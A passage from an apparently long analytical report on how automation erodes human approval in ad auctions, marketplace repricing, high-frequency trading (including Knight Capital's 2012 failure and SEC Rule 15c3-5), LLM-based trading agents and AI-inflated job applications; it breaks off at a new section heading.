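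The log files already contained evidence of waste. Several people told Kroll that the files showed everything, but many buyers did not know what log files were or how to get them. Finance departments received the invoices, and marketing staff rarely helped review them. Of the 67 companies that volunteered for the study, 46 could not get the log data because of legal and other obstacles. The remaining 21 may therefore have had better control than most advertisers.

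The speed of the auctions does not explain this failure. People could not approve each purchase, but they could have written a list of sites before the campaign or read the log files a week later, when no reader was waiting for a page to load. Both would have taken staff time, and the incentives rewarded cheap impressions instead.

ANA's estimate of the total waste calls for more caution. ANA multiplied the 15% share by an $88 billion market to get $13 billion, and expected the full loss to reach at least $20 billion. It believed it could extend its results to the whole market, but the law firm Katten notes that the sample was narrow and all participants had volunteered.

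### Recovery after the study

In its complete report that December, ANA (2023) advised advertisers to list the sites they wanted rather than those they wanted to avoid. New domains appear every day, and a list of approved sites blocks each one until someone accepts it, while an exclusion list lets it through by default. ANA suggested starting with 75 to 100 trusted sellers, who together could provide thousands of good websites. At an hour per seller, one person could check 100 in about two and a half working weeks. ANA also told advertisers to obtain their log data and match the records of the companies involved in each purchase.

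Spending on made-for-advertising sites then fell sharply, according to the quarterly benchmark that ANA began to publish.

| Period | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites |
|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.8% (median advertiser) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.1% |

The 2023 figure of 15% is a share of all the money in the study, while the mid-2025 figure of 0.8% is the median advertiser's share, so half of the advertisers spent a larger share. ANA (2025) noted in August that some in the top quarter still spent up to 28.7% of their money on these sites. Connected television had also grown to 44% of spending, but that explains little of the fall. Even if none of the television money had gone to such sites, a share of 0.8% overall would be only about 1.4% of the rest.

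Approved-site lists probably explain less of the fall in made-for-advertising sites' share of spending than the sequence of events suggests. The number of websites in use fell from 53,799 to 28,958 in the second quarter of 2025, but the median share of spending on made-for-advertising sites was already only 2.3% before that drop. Advertisers were then using more websites than the 44,000 of 2023, so if the counts are comparable, most of the fall in share came before they cut their lists. Advertisers may have used log data to find and drop the worst sites first, or exchanges may have removed them. Money also moved into private marketplaces, auctions open only to invited buyers, which took 87.8% of spending that quarter.

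In November, ANA (2025) reported that the share had fallen further, to 0.39%. ANA (2026) put it at 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026 and named low-quality AI-generated sites as a new kind of site to guard against. The same release gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6% for the whole of 2025, which conflicts with the 0.8% first published for the second quarter. ANA must have revised its figures or changed its measure.

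Changes in who takes part could also explain some of any change in the average. The companies volunteer, and their number rose from 54 to 86 between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, although only 66 actively contributed data. If the newcomers had monitored their campaigns less closely than earlier members, the average would have worsened without any advertiser doing worse. Advertisers that never join may well spend far more on poor sites.

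### Well-run and badly run campaigns

The 2026 benchmarks compare two groups of advertisers that use the same kind of auction but get very different results. They track the share of each dollar that pays for viewable, measurable impressions that are free of fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. In the first quarter, that share was 54.0% for the better-performing group and 32.1% for the other. Intermediary fees differed by only 2.4 percentage points between the groups, while losses to poor quality differed by 19.4. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gives shares of 52.3% and 31.1% for the second quarter.

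All these advertisers faced bidding deadlines of the same order, so differences in deadlines are unlikely to explain the gap, but better limits could. The stronger group used about 19,000 fewer websites and apps in the second quarter and lost 10.4% of its spending to unmeasurable impressions, compared with 22.7% for the weaker group.

Yet the groups appear to be sorted by their results, which would produce a gap even if all the advertisers managed their campaigns equally well. Some kinds of advertising are also harder to measure than others. Fiducia, which developed the benchmark with ANA, has an interest in showing that active management is worthwhile. It reports that the consumer goods company Kimberly-Clark cut its cost per good impression by 31.4% after it began using impression-level data. Comparing one company before and after the change is better evidence than comparing groups, but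 Fiducia chose which company to present.

### When AI agents plan the campaign

Software that bids in auctions still needs a plan, and until recently people at agencies and publishers wrote it. Standards from 2025 and 2026 let AI agents do this work too. Under one of them, the Ad Context Protocol, an advertiser's agent can see what publishers have for sale, agree terms and divide the budget. Its supporters describe it as a layer above the auction. PPC Land reports that Benjamin Masse of the audio advertising company Triton Digital compares OpenRTB to "day trading"; by that analogy, the new protocol manages the portfolio. IAB Tech Lab announced a set of agent standards, AAMP, in February 2026.

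AAMP also includes a framework for the auction itself, the Agentic Real-Time Framework. IAB Tech Lab says it cuts delay by 90%, but nobody has independently verified that figure. In April 2026 Bedrock Platform ran its bidder inside an exchange's data centre, where the exchange says the bidder takes less than five milliseconds to run. These changes could give bidding software more time to compute within the same deadline, but they do not give a person enough time to review a bid.

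PPC Land's account of these standards includes no step that a person must approve. OpenRTB lets each party run its business as it likes, and if the agent standards do the same, each firm will decide which steps need a person's approval. People could approve the total budget, the advertisement, the list of sellers and the finished plan. Approving the plan would closely resemble the old practice of signing an insertion order.

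No reader is waiting while agents negotiate a plan, so the deadline that removed people from the auction does not apply. Agents could still race to answer first, as in the simulated market, unless buyers collect proposals until a fixed time. An exchange already sets such a deadline with tmax, and a campaign planner could allow a day instead of 120 milliseconds.

Approving a plan is also cheap when plans change only every few weeks. At the average price in ANA's 2023 data, a $50,000 plan buys about 14 million impressions. Five hours of review by a person paid $30 an hour costs $150, or 0.3% of the spending. If agents renegotiated every hour, the 24 daily reviews would take 120 hours and cost $3,600, so a firm would have to let most changes through unread or limit how often its agent may make them.

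## Automatic repricing by online sellers

Repricing software watches rivals' prices and adjusts a seller's own price by a rule, without the seller reading each change. The pressure to work this way comes from rival sellers and from how a marketplace picks which seller's offer to show. Sellers face no auction deadline, and most of their customers are people who shop at human pace. Repricing therefore helps to test whether competition alone can eliminate human approval.

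### How the rules work

Several sellers often offer the same product on a single Amazon page. The page features one of them in the Buy Box, which shows that seller's price next to the purchase buttons (Friedler, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design*). The other sellers appear behind a link further down, which many buyers may never see. Amazon does not publish its rule for choosing the featured seller, but observers generally believe it depends on price, past performance and other factors.

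The simplest repricing rules are based on a rival's price. Software can, for example, keep a seller's price $1 below its rivals', according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012). Commercial dashboards also let sellers choose a different response for each situation. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of such a dashboard for an experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*.

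| Situation | What the seller can choose |
|---|---|
| The seller has won the Buy Box | Keep the price, set a fixed price, or move it relative to the seller's own or the rival's price |
| The seller has lost the Buy Box | The same options |
| The rule calls for a price below the floor | Go to the floor, go to the ceiling, or stay at the current price |
| The rule calls for a price above the ceiling | The same options |

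The floor and ceiling are preset limits, and they are what remains of the human checkpoint.

Suppose a hardware shop and a kitchen shop sell the same kettle, and Amazon always features the cheaper offer in the Buy Box. Both owners tell their software to stay $1 below the other shop, and both set a ceiling of $20. The hardware shop's floor is $12 and the kitchen shop's is $15. The kitchen shop starts at $20, so the hardware shop goes to $19, the kitchen shop to $18, and so on until the hardware shop reaches $15. The kitchen shop's rule now calls for $14, which is below its floor. If its owner has set the software to keep the current price in that case, the kitchen shop stays at $16 and the hardware shop keeps the Buy Box at $15.

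If the owner chose to go back to the ceiling, the kitchen shop raises its price to $20, the hardware shop raises its price to $19, and the price war starts again. Suppose one kettle sells after every price change. Buyers then pay $19, $18, $17, $16, $15 and $15 over one cycle, an average of $16.67 instead of $15. The kitchen shop makes two of every six sales instead of none. Hillenbrand and colleagues write that the economist Leon Musolff has studied such cycles of gradual undercutting and steep resets in online commerce, and they cite his 2026 paper on price wars.

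The kettle's price never settles because of how the marketplace awards the Buy Box. Friedler and colleagues show in a mathematical model that no set of prices is stable if the platform always features the cheapest seller, because whatever price the sellers share, one of them gains by charging slightly less. Prices can be stable if the platform picks at random among all sellers below a fixed price, because sellers then gain nothing by undercutting each other.

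*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) quotes a vendor that advertises a reaction time of 90 seconds. At that speed, the kettle cycle would take nine minutes and each shop would change its price 480 times a day. A person who took a minute to review each change would need eight hours a day for one kettle. If the kitchen shop took an hour to approve each change, its price would stay at $20 while the hardware shop held the Buy Box at $19. The owner's time is better used to set the price floor, the price ceiling and the instruction for what the software does when it reaches either one.

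### Who wins the Buy Box

Sellers who automate their pricing seem to win the Buy Box more often. The main evidence comes from Chen, Mislove and Wilson's 2016 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They used both simulation and observation, and concluded that sellers whose software keeps prices low relative to competitors probably gain a large advantage, according to Friedler and colleagues.

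Low prices only partly explain why Amazon was much more likely to feature sellers who used automatic repricing software. Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus* gives Wilson's figure that 60% of these sellers charged more than the lowest price available.

This fits the strong form of the claim, since sellers who approve each price by hand appear to lose sales to those who don't. But businesses that buy repricing software may also be larger, ship faster or have better customer ratings, and Amazon may favour them for those reasons.

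### A book for $23.7 million

A pricing rule based only on a rival's price can raise prices uncontrollably if the seller sets no ceiling. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

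The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, each based their price on the other's. Profnath's software set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to undercut it. Bordeebook's software set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A seller might charge 27% more than its rival if it did not own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy whenever an order came in.

Each rule was harmless alone. Together, they raised both prices every time the two sellers had each repriced once:

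0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round therefore added about 26.8%. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) records that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed. That is 10.78 times bordeebook's first recorded price, so the number of rounds *n* satisfies

1.2684ⁿ = 10.78, which gives *n* = ln 10.78 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 10

Eisen watched the prices from April 8 to 18, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), so each seller changed its price about once a day. A person could easily have approved changes at that rate, but apparently neither seller looked at the price until it had passed $20 million. If the price had risen at the same pace from $50, it would have taken about 45 days to reach the price that Eisen's colleague first saw.

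A ceiling of $200 on both copies would have stopped the rise on the sixth day. A $200 ceiling on profnath's copy alone would have capped bordeebook's price at 1.270589 × $200, or about $254. The sellers could also have set their software to hold any increase of more than 20% until a person approved it. That would have held the book's price increase on the first day, but it would also have held the kitchen shop's reset from $16 to $20, which happened every nine minutes.

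The same mechanism can push prices down. If two sellers each stay 1% below the other, the price falls by about 2% a round. If both stay $1 below and change prices every 90 seconds, a $20 kettle reaches $1 after 19 changes, in less than half an hour. Having no minimum price is usually more dangerous than having no maximum. A seller whose price is far too high loses sales, but one that sells 100 kettles for $1 each after paying $12 for them loses $1,100, possibly before anyone is awake to notice.

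### Five retailers that reprice at different speeds

Large retailers that sell through their own websites face milder competition because they aren't competing for a Buy Box. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They compared identical packages of seven brands and replaced the retailers' names with letters.

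| Retailer | When it changed prices | Average price compared with A | Price changes a day in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – | About 236 |
| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher | About 12 |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher | Fewer than 1 |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher | About 1 |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher | About 1 |

The last column is the number of products multiplied by the average number of price changes per product. If each change took a minute to review, a reviewer at seller A would spend about four hours a day on allergy medicines alone. At seller D or E, the same work would take a few minutes a week.

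A and B also responded to the slower retailers. In the three days after D changed a price, A made 13% more changes than usual to the same product, and B made 34% more. These responses came within about 48 to 72 hours, which would have left plenty of time for a person to approve them. The greater obstacle to human review was the number of prices. Brown and MacKay note that large online retailers sell several thousand products, and that having people regularly update all the prices would be extremely costly.

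The price gaps in the table may have causes other than repricing speed. Brown and MacKay found that differences in shipping and distribution costs do not explain the gaps, but differences in customers are harder to rule out. To account for customer differences, they fitted a model to the retailers' average prices and their market shares, which they estimated from Google searches. In the model, average prices were 5.2% higher and total profits 9.6% higher with the retailers' actual mix of speeds than if all five set prices simultaneously.

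The same model implies that speed explains very little of the large price gaps. If all five retailers set prices simultaneously, D and E would still charge 32% and 36% more than A, slightly above the 28% and 32% that the model gives for their actual schedules. In the model, D and E can charge more mainly because a larger share of their customers consider no other retailer. This loyalty is inferred, not measured, because the model attributes to customers whatever speed and equal costs cannot explain. Even so, the result makes the 30% gap weak evidence of how slowness affects a retailer's prices.

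### Why a slow seller may stay slow

D and E kept to their weekly pricing schedules for a year and a half while faster rivals reacted to their prices. Brown and MacKay use an example of two sellers with no costs to explain how this can be profitable. Customers see the sellers as similar but not identical, so the more expensive one still makes some sales. If the sellers charge *p* and *r*, the first sells 1 − *p* + *r* units and the second sells 1 − *r* + *p*.

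If both sellers set prices at the same moment, each takes the other's price as given. The first seller's profit is *p*(1 − *p* + *r*), which is highest at *p* = (1 + *r*)/2. The same holds for the second, so both charge 1, sell one unit and earn a profit of 1.

Now suppose the second seller can reprice instantly while the first must fix its price for the week. The fast seller will always respond with *r* = (1 + *p*)/2, and the slow seller knows this. Its profit is therefore

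*p*(1 − *p* + (1 + *p*)/2) = *p*(3 − *p*)/2

This is highest at *p* = 1.5, and the fast seller responds with 1.25.

| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Units sold | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Profit | 1.125 | 1.5625 |

The slow seller has little reason to cut its price, because the fast one would respond by cutting its own. It therefore charges more and lets the fast seller undercut it. The slow seller sells 40% less than its rival and earns less, but it still earns 12.5% more than if both were equally fast. If it bought the same software, both sellers' profits would return to 1, the equal-speed level. Both earn more when their speeds differ, so Brown and MacKay expect firms to settle at different speeds.

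In the example, the slow seller loses sales but still has no reason to match its rival's speed. This weakens the strong form of the claim, which assumes that a firm losing sales to a faster rival must speed up or fail.

However, the result depends on how the fast sellers use their software. Brown and MacKay also consider two fast sellers that each commit to a pricing rule, which the software follows between updates even when another price would earn more at that moment. If each rule is "charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price", both sellers charge 1.5 and earn 1.5, because neither can gain by deviating. A slow seller earning 1.125 would then do better by automating too. But such rules can also lead to many other outcomes, including the profit of 1, so the slow seller cannot be sure of the gain.

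The result also depends on customers seeing a difference between the shops. The kitchen shop sells the same kettle on the same Amazon page as its competitor, so if Amazon features only the cheaper offer, the shop may sell almost nothing when its weekly price is higher. A pharmacy chain with its own website and regular customers can keep selling at a higher price much more easily. Slow pricing should therefore last longer on retailers' own sites than in Amazon's Buy Box.

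Other evidence suggests that faster pricing is more profitable. Brown and MacKay cite laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson in which participants who used automatic price matching earned more than those who set prices by hand. They also cite news reports that access to Jet.com's pricing technology was a major benefit of Walmart's 2016 merger with the company.

Brown and MacKay observed prices, not the decisions behind them, so their data do not show whether people approved the slow retailers' prices. The regular timing suggests that software carried out the weekly updates. Brown and MacKay suggest that slow repricing may fit a retailer's marketing or make its stock easier to manage. At about one change a day, D and E had time for a person to check every new price. A counterexample to the strong form would need people who still approve each transaction, so the five retailers do not refute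 it. They do show that a market with fast software can leave enough time for review.

### How the dashboard shapes the rules

If people no longer approve prices, they influence them through the rules they write, and the companies that sell repricing software can influence those rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested this with 966 online participants in fixed pairs. Each participant wrote a pricing rule, and the two rules then competed for 50 rounds. In each round, the seller with the lower price won the Buy Box and sold one unit, with ties settled by a coin toss. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and sellers had no costs.

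Participants had ten minutes to write their first rule. They played five games of 50 rounds and had five minutes to revise the rule before each later game. Only the information and help on the dashboard varied, so every participant could write the same range of rules.

| Version of the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Basic | 3.43 |
| Chatbot giving neutral advice | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
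| Warning and a chatbot that favoured higher profits | 4.15 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning and one recommended rule, available at a click | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot had no statistically detectable effect on prices. All the versions with a warning raised prices, and the recommended rule raised them most. This rule, known as tit-for-tat, starts at 10 and then matches the rival's last price. Two sellers who both use it charge 10 throughout and earn an average of 5 a round, compared with 1 if both charge the minimum price of 2. Undercutting gains very little because the rival's rule matches the lower price in the next round.

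The recommendation worked even though only 40% of the rules in that group were tit-for-tat. With the basic dashboard, about 8% were tit-for-tat, and roughly a third undercut the rival or lowered the seller's own price after losing the Buy Box. Participants rarely wrote cycling rules like the kitchen shop's unless the menu offered one. When it did, 30% of the rules were cycling rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that real sellers may use such cycles mainly because software providers promote them.

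Some of the price increase came from both sellers seeing the same advice. In replays of the first game's rules against opponents who had used the basic dashboard, the warning raised prices by 0.33 instead of 0.70, and the recommended rule by 0.63 instead of 1.85. The replays used only the first of the five games, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that a provider can raise prices even if only some sellers use its tools.

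Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that human control does not protect buyers from a provider's influence, because that influence reaches them through the people who write the rules. This is a problem for the weak form of the claim, which relies on people to set good limits. A seller who accepts a recommended rule may also be satisfied with it, since the buyer pays the higher price.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how well sellers protect themselves. The researchers fixed the floor at 2 and the ceiling at 10, so participants could not forget to set them, as the booksellers apparently did. Participants were not professional sellers, and buyers bought one unit in every round whatever the price, whereas in a real market higher prices would drive some of them away.

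Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models write the rules instead of people. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, produced lower prices than people with the basic dashboard. GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced higher prices than any human group when its reasoning mode was on. When the researchers mixed the models, pairs in which both used a reasoning mode reached an average price of 5.20, about the same as people with the recommended rule, though there were only 15 such pairs. The average across all 75 mixed pairs was 3.55, not significantly different from people with the basic dashboard.

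Hillenbrand and colleagues report that the commercial tools Seller Snap, Feedvisor and Aura offer modes in which AI replaces the rules that sellers used to write. Amazon's own Seller Assistant can also change prices, but it asks for the seller's approval.

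## Electronic trading and quotes that go stale

Stale quotes are most dangerous in securities markets, because some traders run software that searches for them and immediately takes everything on offer. A dealer can lose money on the full amount it quoted because of a delay far too short for a person to notice.

### Why a posted price is a risk

A market maker is a trading firm that offers both to buy and to sell the same share, and earns the gap between its two prices. Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. It earns £10 from each ordinary customer who accepts either offer in full. But anyone can accept an offer until the market maker withdraws it, including someone who has just seen news that changes the share's value.

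Good news then raises the value to £10.10. The £10.01 offer is now a stale quote, and a trader who buys all 1,000 shares gains £90 at the market maker's expense. If the trader's software takes 30 microseconds (millionths of a second) to react, the market maker's loss depends on its own reaction time as follows.

| Who withdraws the old price | Time taken | Market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Software faster than the trader's | 20 microseconds | £0 |
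| Slightly slower software | 40 microseconds | £90 |
| A person who presses a button at once | 250,000 microseconds | £90 |
| A person who considers the news for a minute | 60,000,000 microseconds | £90 |

A shopkeeper who corrects a price in half the time roughly halves the loss. The market maker loses the whole £90 unless it corrects its quote before the trader acts on it, so speeding up a human reviewer saves nothing.

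One such loss cancels the earnings from nine ordinary trades, so the market maker loses money at these prices if more than one in ten of its trades are with fast traders. It then has to widen the gap. At £9.98 and £10.02, it earns £20 from an ordinary trade and loses £80 to a fast trader, so it breaks even when one trade in five is with a fast trader. Ordinary investors then pay an extra penny a share, although they took no part in the race.

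### Races on the London Stock Exchange

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022) measured how often traders race for stale quotes. Ordinary market records omit the traders who lost these races, so the researchers obtained the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's rejections, for 350 large UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

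In the study, a race was an event in which at least two participants tried to take or withdraw the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest trader needed another 29 to respond to the result. Chance alone would have produced fewer than four such coincidences a day in an average share among the 100 largest companies, far below the actual figures for those shares.

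| Measure | Average share among the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Races a day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Total time taken up by races in a day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of trading volume | About 22% |
| Average profit from a race | About £2 |

Human reaction time is at least 25,000 times longer than the usual winning margin in a race between trading messages. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random differences in processing.

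Races cost investors only about half a basis point (0.005%) of what they trade, or £5 on £100,000 of shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races, such as frequent batch auctions, would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. They put the total at stake in races at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined.

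### Why people stopped setting each quote

People on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades until the 1990s and early 2000s. Losses on stale quotes gave market makers a strong reason to stop having people make individual pricing decisions. Even if software withdrew each old price immediately, a person who took 20 seconds to approve a new one after every race to trade on a stale quote would leave the market maker without a quote for about a third of the trading day.

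The evidence that this loss led firms to replace people with machines is indirect, because Aquilina and colleagues measured a market that had automated years earlier. People also would not have been able to approve every message at the volume in their data, which was about 150,000 messages per stock per day, or roughly five a second, counting both directions. Electronic trading also lowered trading costs overall, so firms had reasons to automate even without faster rivals.

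Nor do faster firms drive out every slower one. The six firms that won the most races took 82% of them, but other firms had posted 58% of the quotes, by value, that traders took in races. The researchers' theory explains how slower firms can keep quoting. Suppose six fast firms are equally likely to win any race. A quote earns an average of *R* from ordinary customers, and whoever posted it loses an average of *L* if somebody else always wins the race. A fast firm that posts the quote earns *R* and loses the race five times in six. If it leaves the quote to somebody slower and races for it instead, it wins *L* one time in six. The two choices are equally good when

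*R* − (5/6)*L* = (1/6)*L*, which gives *R* = *L*

A slow firm loses every race and so earns *R* − *L*, which is zero. It breaks even and can stay in the market.

A market maker whose staff approved every quote would be a slow firm of this kind, and it would have no earnings left to pay them. Slow software can survive on much smaller earnings because one program can quote prices for hundreds of different shares. The market maker's losses to faster traders and its wages therefore add up, as they did for the seller with a $5 margin. People still arrange some large trades.

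### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

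Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the whole order. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to the function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

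Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

Between about 8:01 on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function as the source of an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

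When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight's senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up at the open. But their monitoring screen could not block orders, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which turned on the old function there too.

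No person could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but Knight had time to double-check the software installation, which it carried out over several days with no counterparty waiting. It skipped that check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the failure. Fast trading made the omission far more expensive, because the software sent millions of wrong orders while staff were still looking for the cause.

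Knight had a warning ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

### Automated checks with human thresholds

The law already required better controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and its first requirements took effect in July 2011. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must do the following before an order reaches the market:

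1. Reject orders whose price or size falls outside set limits, whether singly or over a short period.
2. Reject orders that appear to be duplicates.
3. Block any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.

The firm-wide threshold works as an emergency stop. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second, and a connected firm-wide threshold of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion, it would have been about $7 million by then.

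Knight had some automated limits. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the opening, and all 212 faulty orders were of that kind.

Under the rule, people choose the thresholds, review the controls and answer for them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, explains in *Market Access Rule* that the chief executive's annual certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls. This puts the weak form of the claim into law, and Knight's case shows how it can fail. Its staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

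Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. He certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls met the rule, and he did not notice the difference. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. One failure cannot show how well such controls work elsewhere, because an order that software blocks causes no loss to investigate.

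### Trading agents built on language models

AI agents can now trade shares for ordinary investors, but many published designs lack controls that work independently of the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assessed 15 academic designs for trading systems built on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs come with working code, but none enforces a stop-loss (an order to sell once losses reach a set level) or a position limit outside the model. One of the seven papers describes a stop-loss that is missing from its code.

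Wang and Saxena compare these designs with Rule 15c3-5 and with the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading. The European rules require automated checks before each order and a "kill" function that can cancel all unfilled orders.

The comparison covers research designs, not the products that investors use. None of the released code can send orders to a broker, so anyone who connects it to a live account can add limits, and the broker's checks still apply. But those checks may offer little protection, because an investor who sells 300 shares they already own is unlikely to break a credit limit.

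These agents are also slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. Such an agent would lose every race for a stale quote, as would a person, so its loss limits need to run on separate, faster software.

Wang and Saxena estimated the damage the missing controls could do by asking three 2026 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what to do with 300 shares after a fake report of a regulatory investigation. The models' answer was to sell in 77% to 100% of cases, and almost always to sell everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like any one of these models, the fake report caused a crash of at least 5% in every run.

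| Control outside the model | Average deepest fall in price after the fake report |
|---|---|
| None | About 9.6% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% |
| New orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% |

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any run with the fake report.

The action an agent takes at its limit matters as much as where the limit is set. When the agents sold at a 3% loss instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Prices also fell further when agents decided more often. In a separate test, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents, by 17.3% with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model deciding every 240 seconds, and by 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds.

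The size of these effects depends on how the simulation times the agents' decisions. Most runs gave every agent the same decision cycle length, which concentrated their sales within four minutes. When the cycles varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the fake report in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

A drawback of freezing orders is that ordinary trading can also trigger the freeze. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the freeze started an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, and 0.2 times when Wang and Saxena set it to respond only to sharper falls. A person has to choose between more false alarms and slower protection, and can do so before trading starts.

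## Job applications and code submissions in numbers no one can read

An employer can take weeks to read a job application, and a software project can take weeks to answer a bug report, unlike bidders in an advertising auction or traders racing for a stale quote. But language models now let people produce applications and reports with almost no effort, while judging one still takes a person minutes, hours or even days. By the queue formula, the backlog never clears once items arrive faster than people can read them.

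### More applications for every job

*AI sludge has entered the job search* (The Star, 2025) reported that LinkedIn was receiving an average of 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025, over 45% more than a year earlier. That is almost 16 million a day. In October, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025) quoted a LinkedIn representative who gave the same growth but a lower rate, nearly 9,500 a minute.

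LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, has since said that job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). That is hard to reconcile with a 45% rise in a single year, unless Shapero meant applications per person rather than the site's total.

Counts per job are a better measure of a recruiter's workload. The hiring platform Greenhouse analysed more than 640 million applications and found that the average opening drew 116 in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). The recruiting firm Ashby counts roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Ya Libnan's *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn’t* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

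Language models are only part of the cause of the rise in job applications. Burleigh notes that US job openings fell to a five-month low in August 2026 and that monthly hiring was near a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic. City AM's *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze* attributes the rise to both AI and a slowing economy. Ashby measures growth from early 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so some of that growth may also have come before ChatGPT.

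At a minute each, a person could read 244 applications in about four hours. Even the 1,000 that Caldwell reports some popular roles draw over a weekend would take about two working days. At $30 an hour, reading 291 applications costs about $145 per hire, which is little next to a year's salary. A recruiter with 20 openings at 244 applications each would need 81 hours. Employers could in principle hire enough people to read everything, but most have decided not to pay for it.

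### Screening software came first

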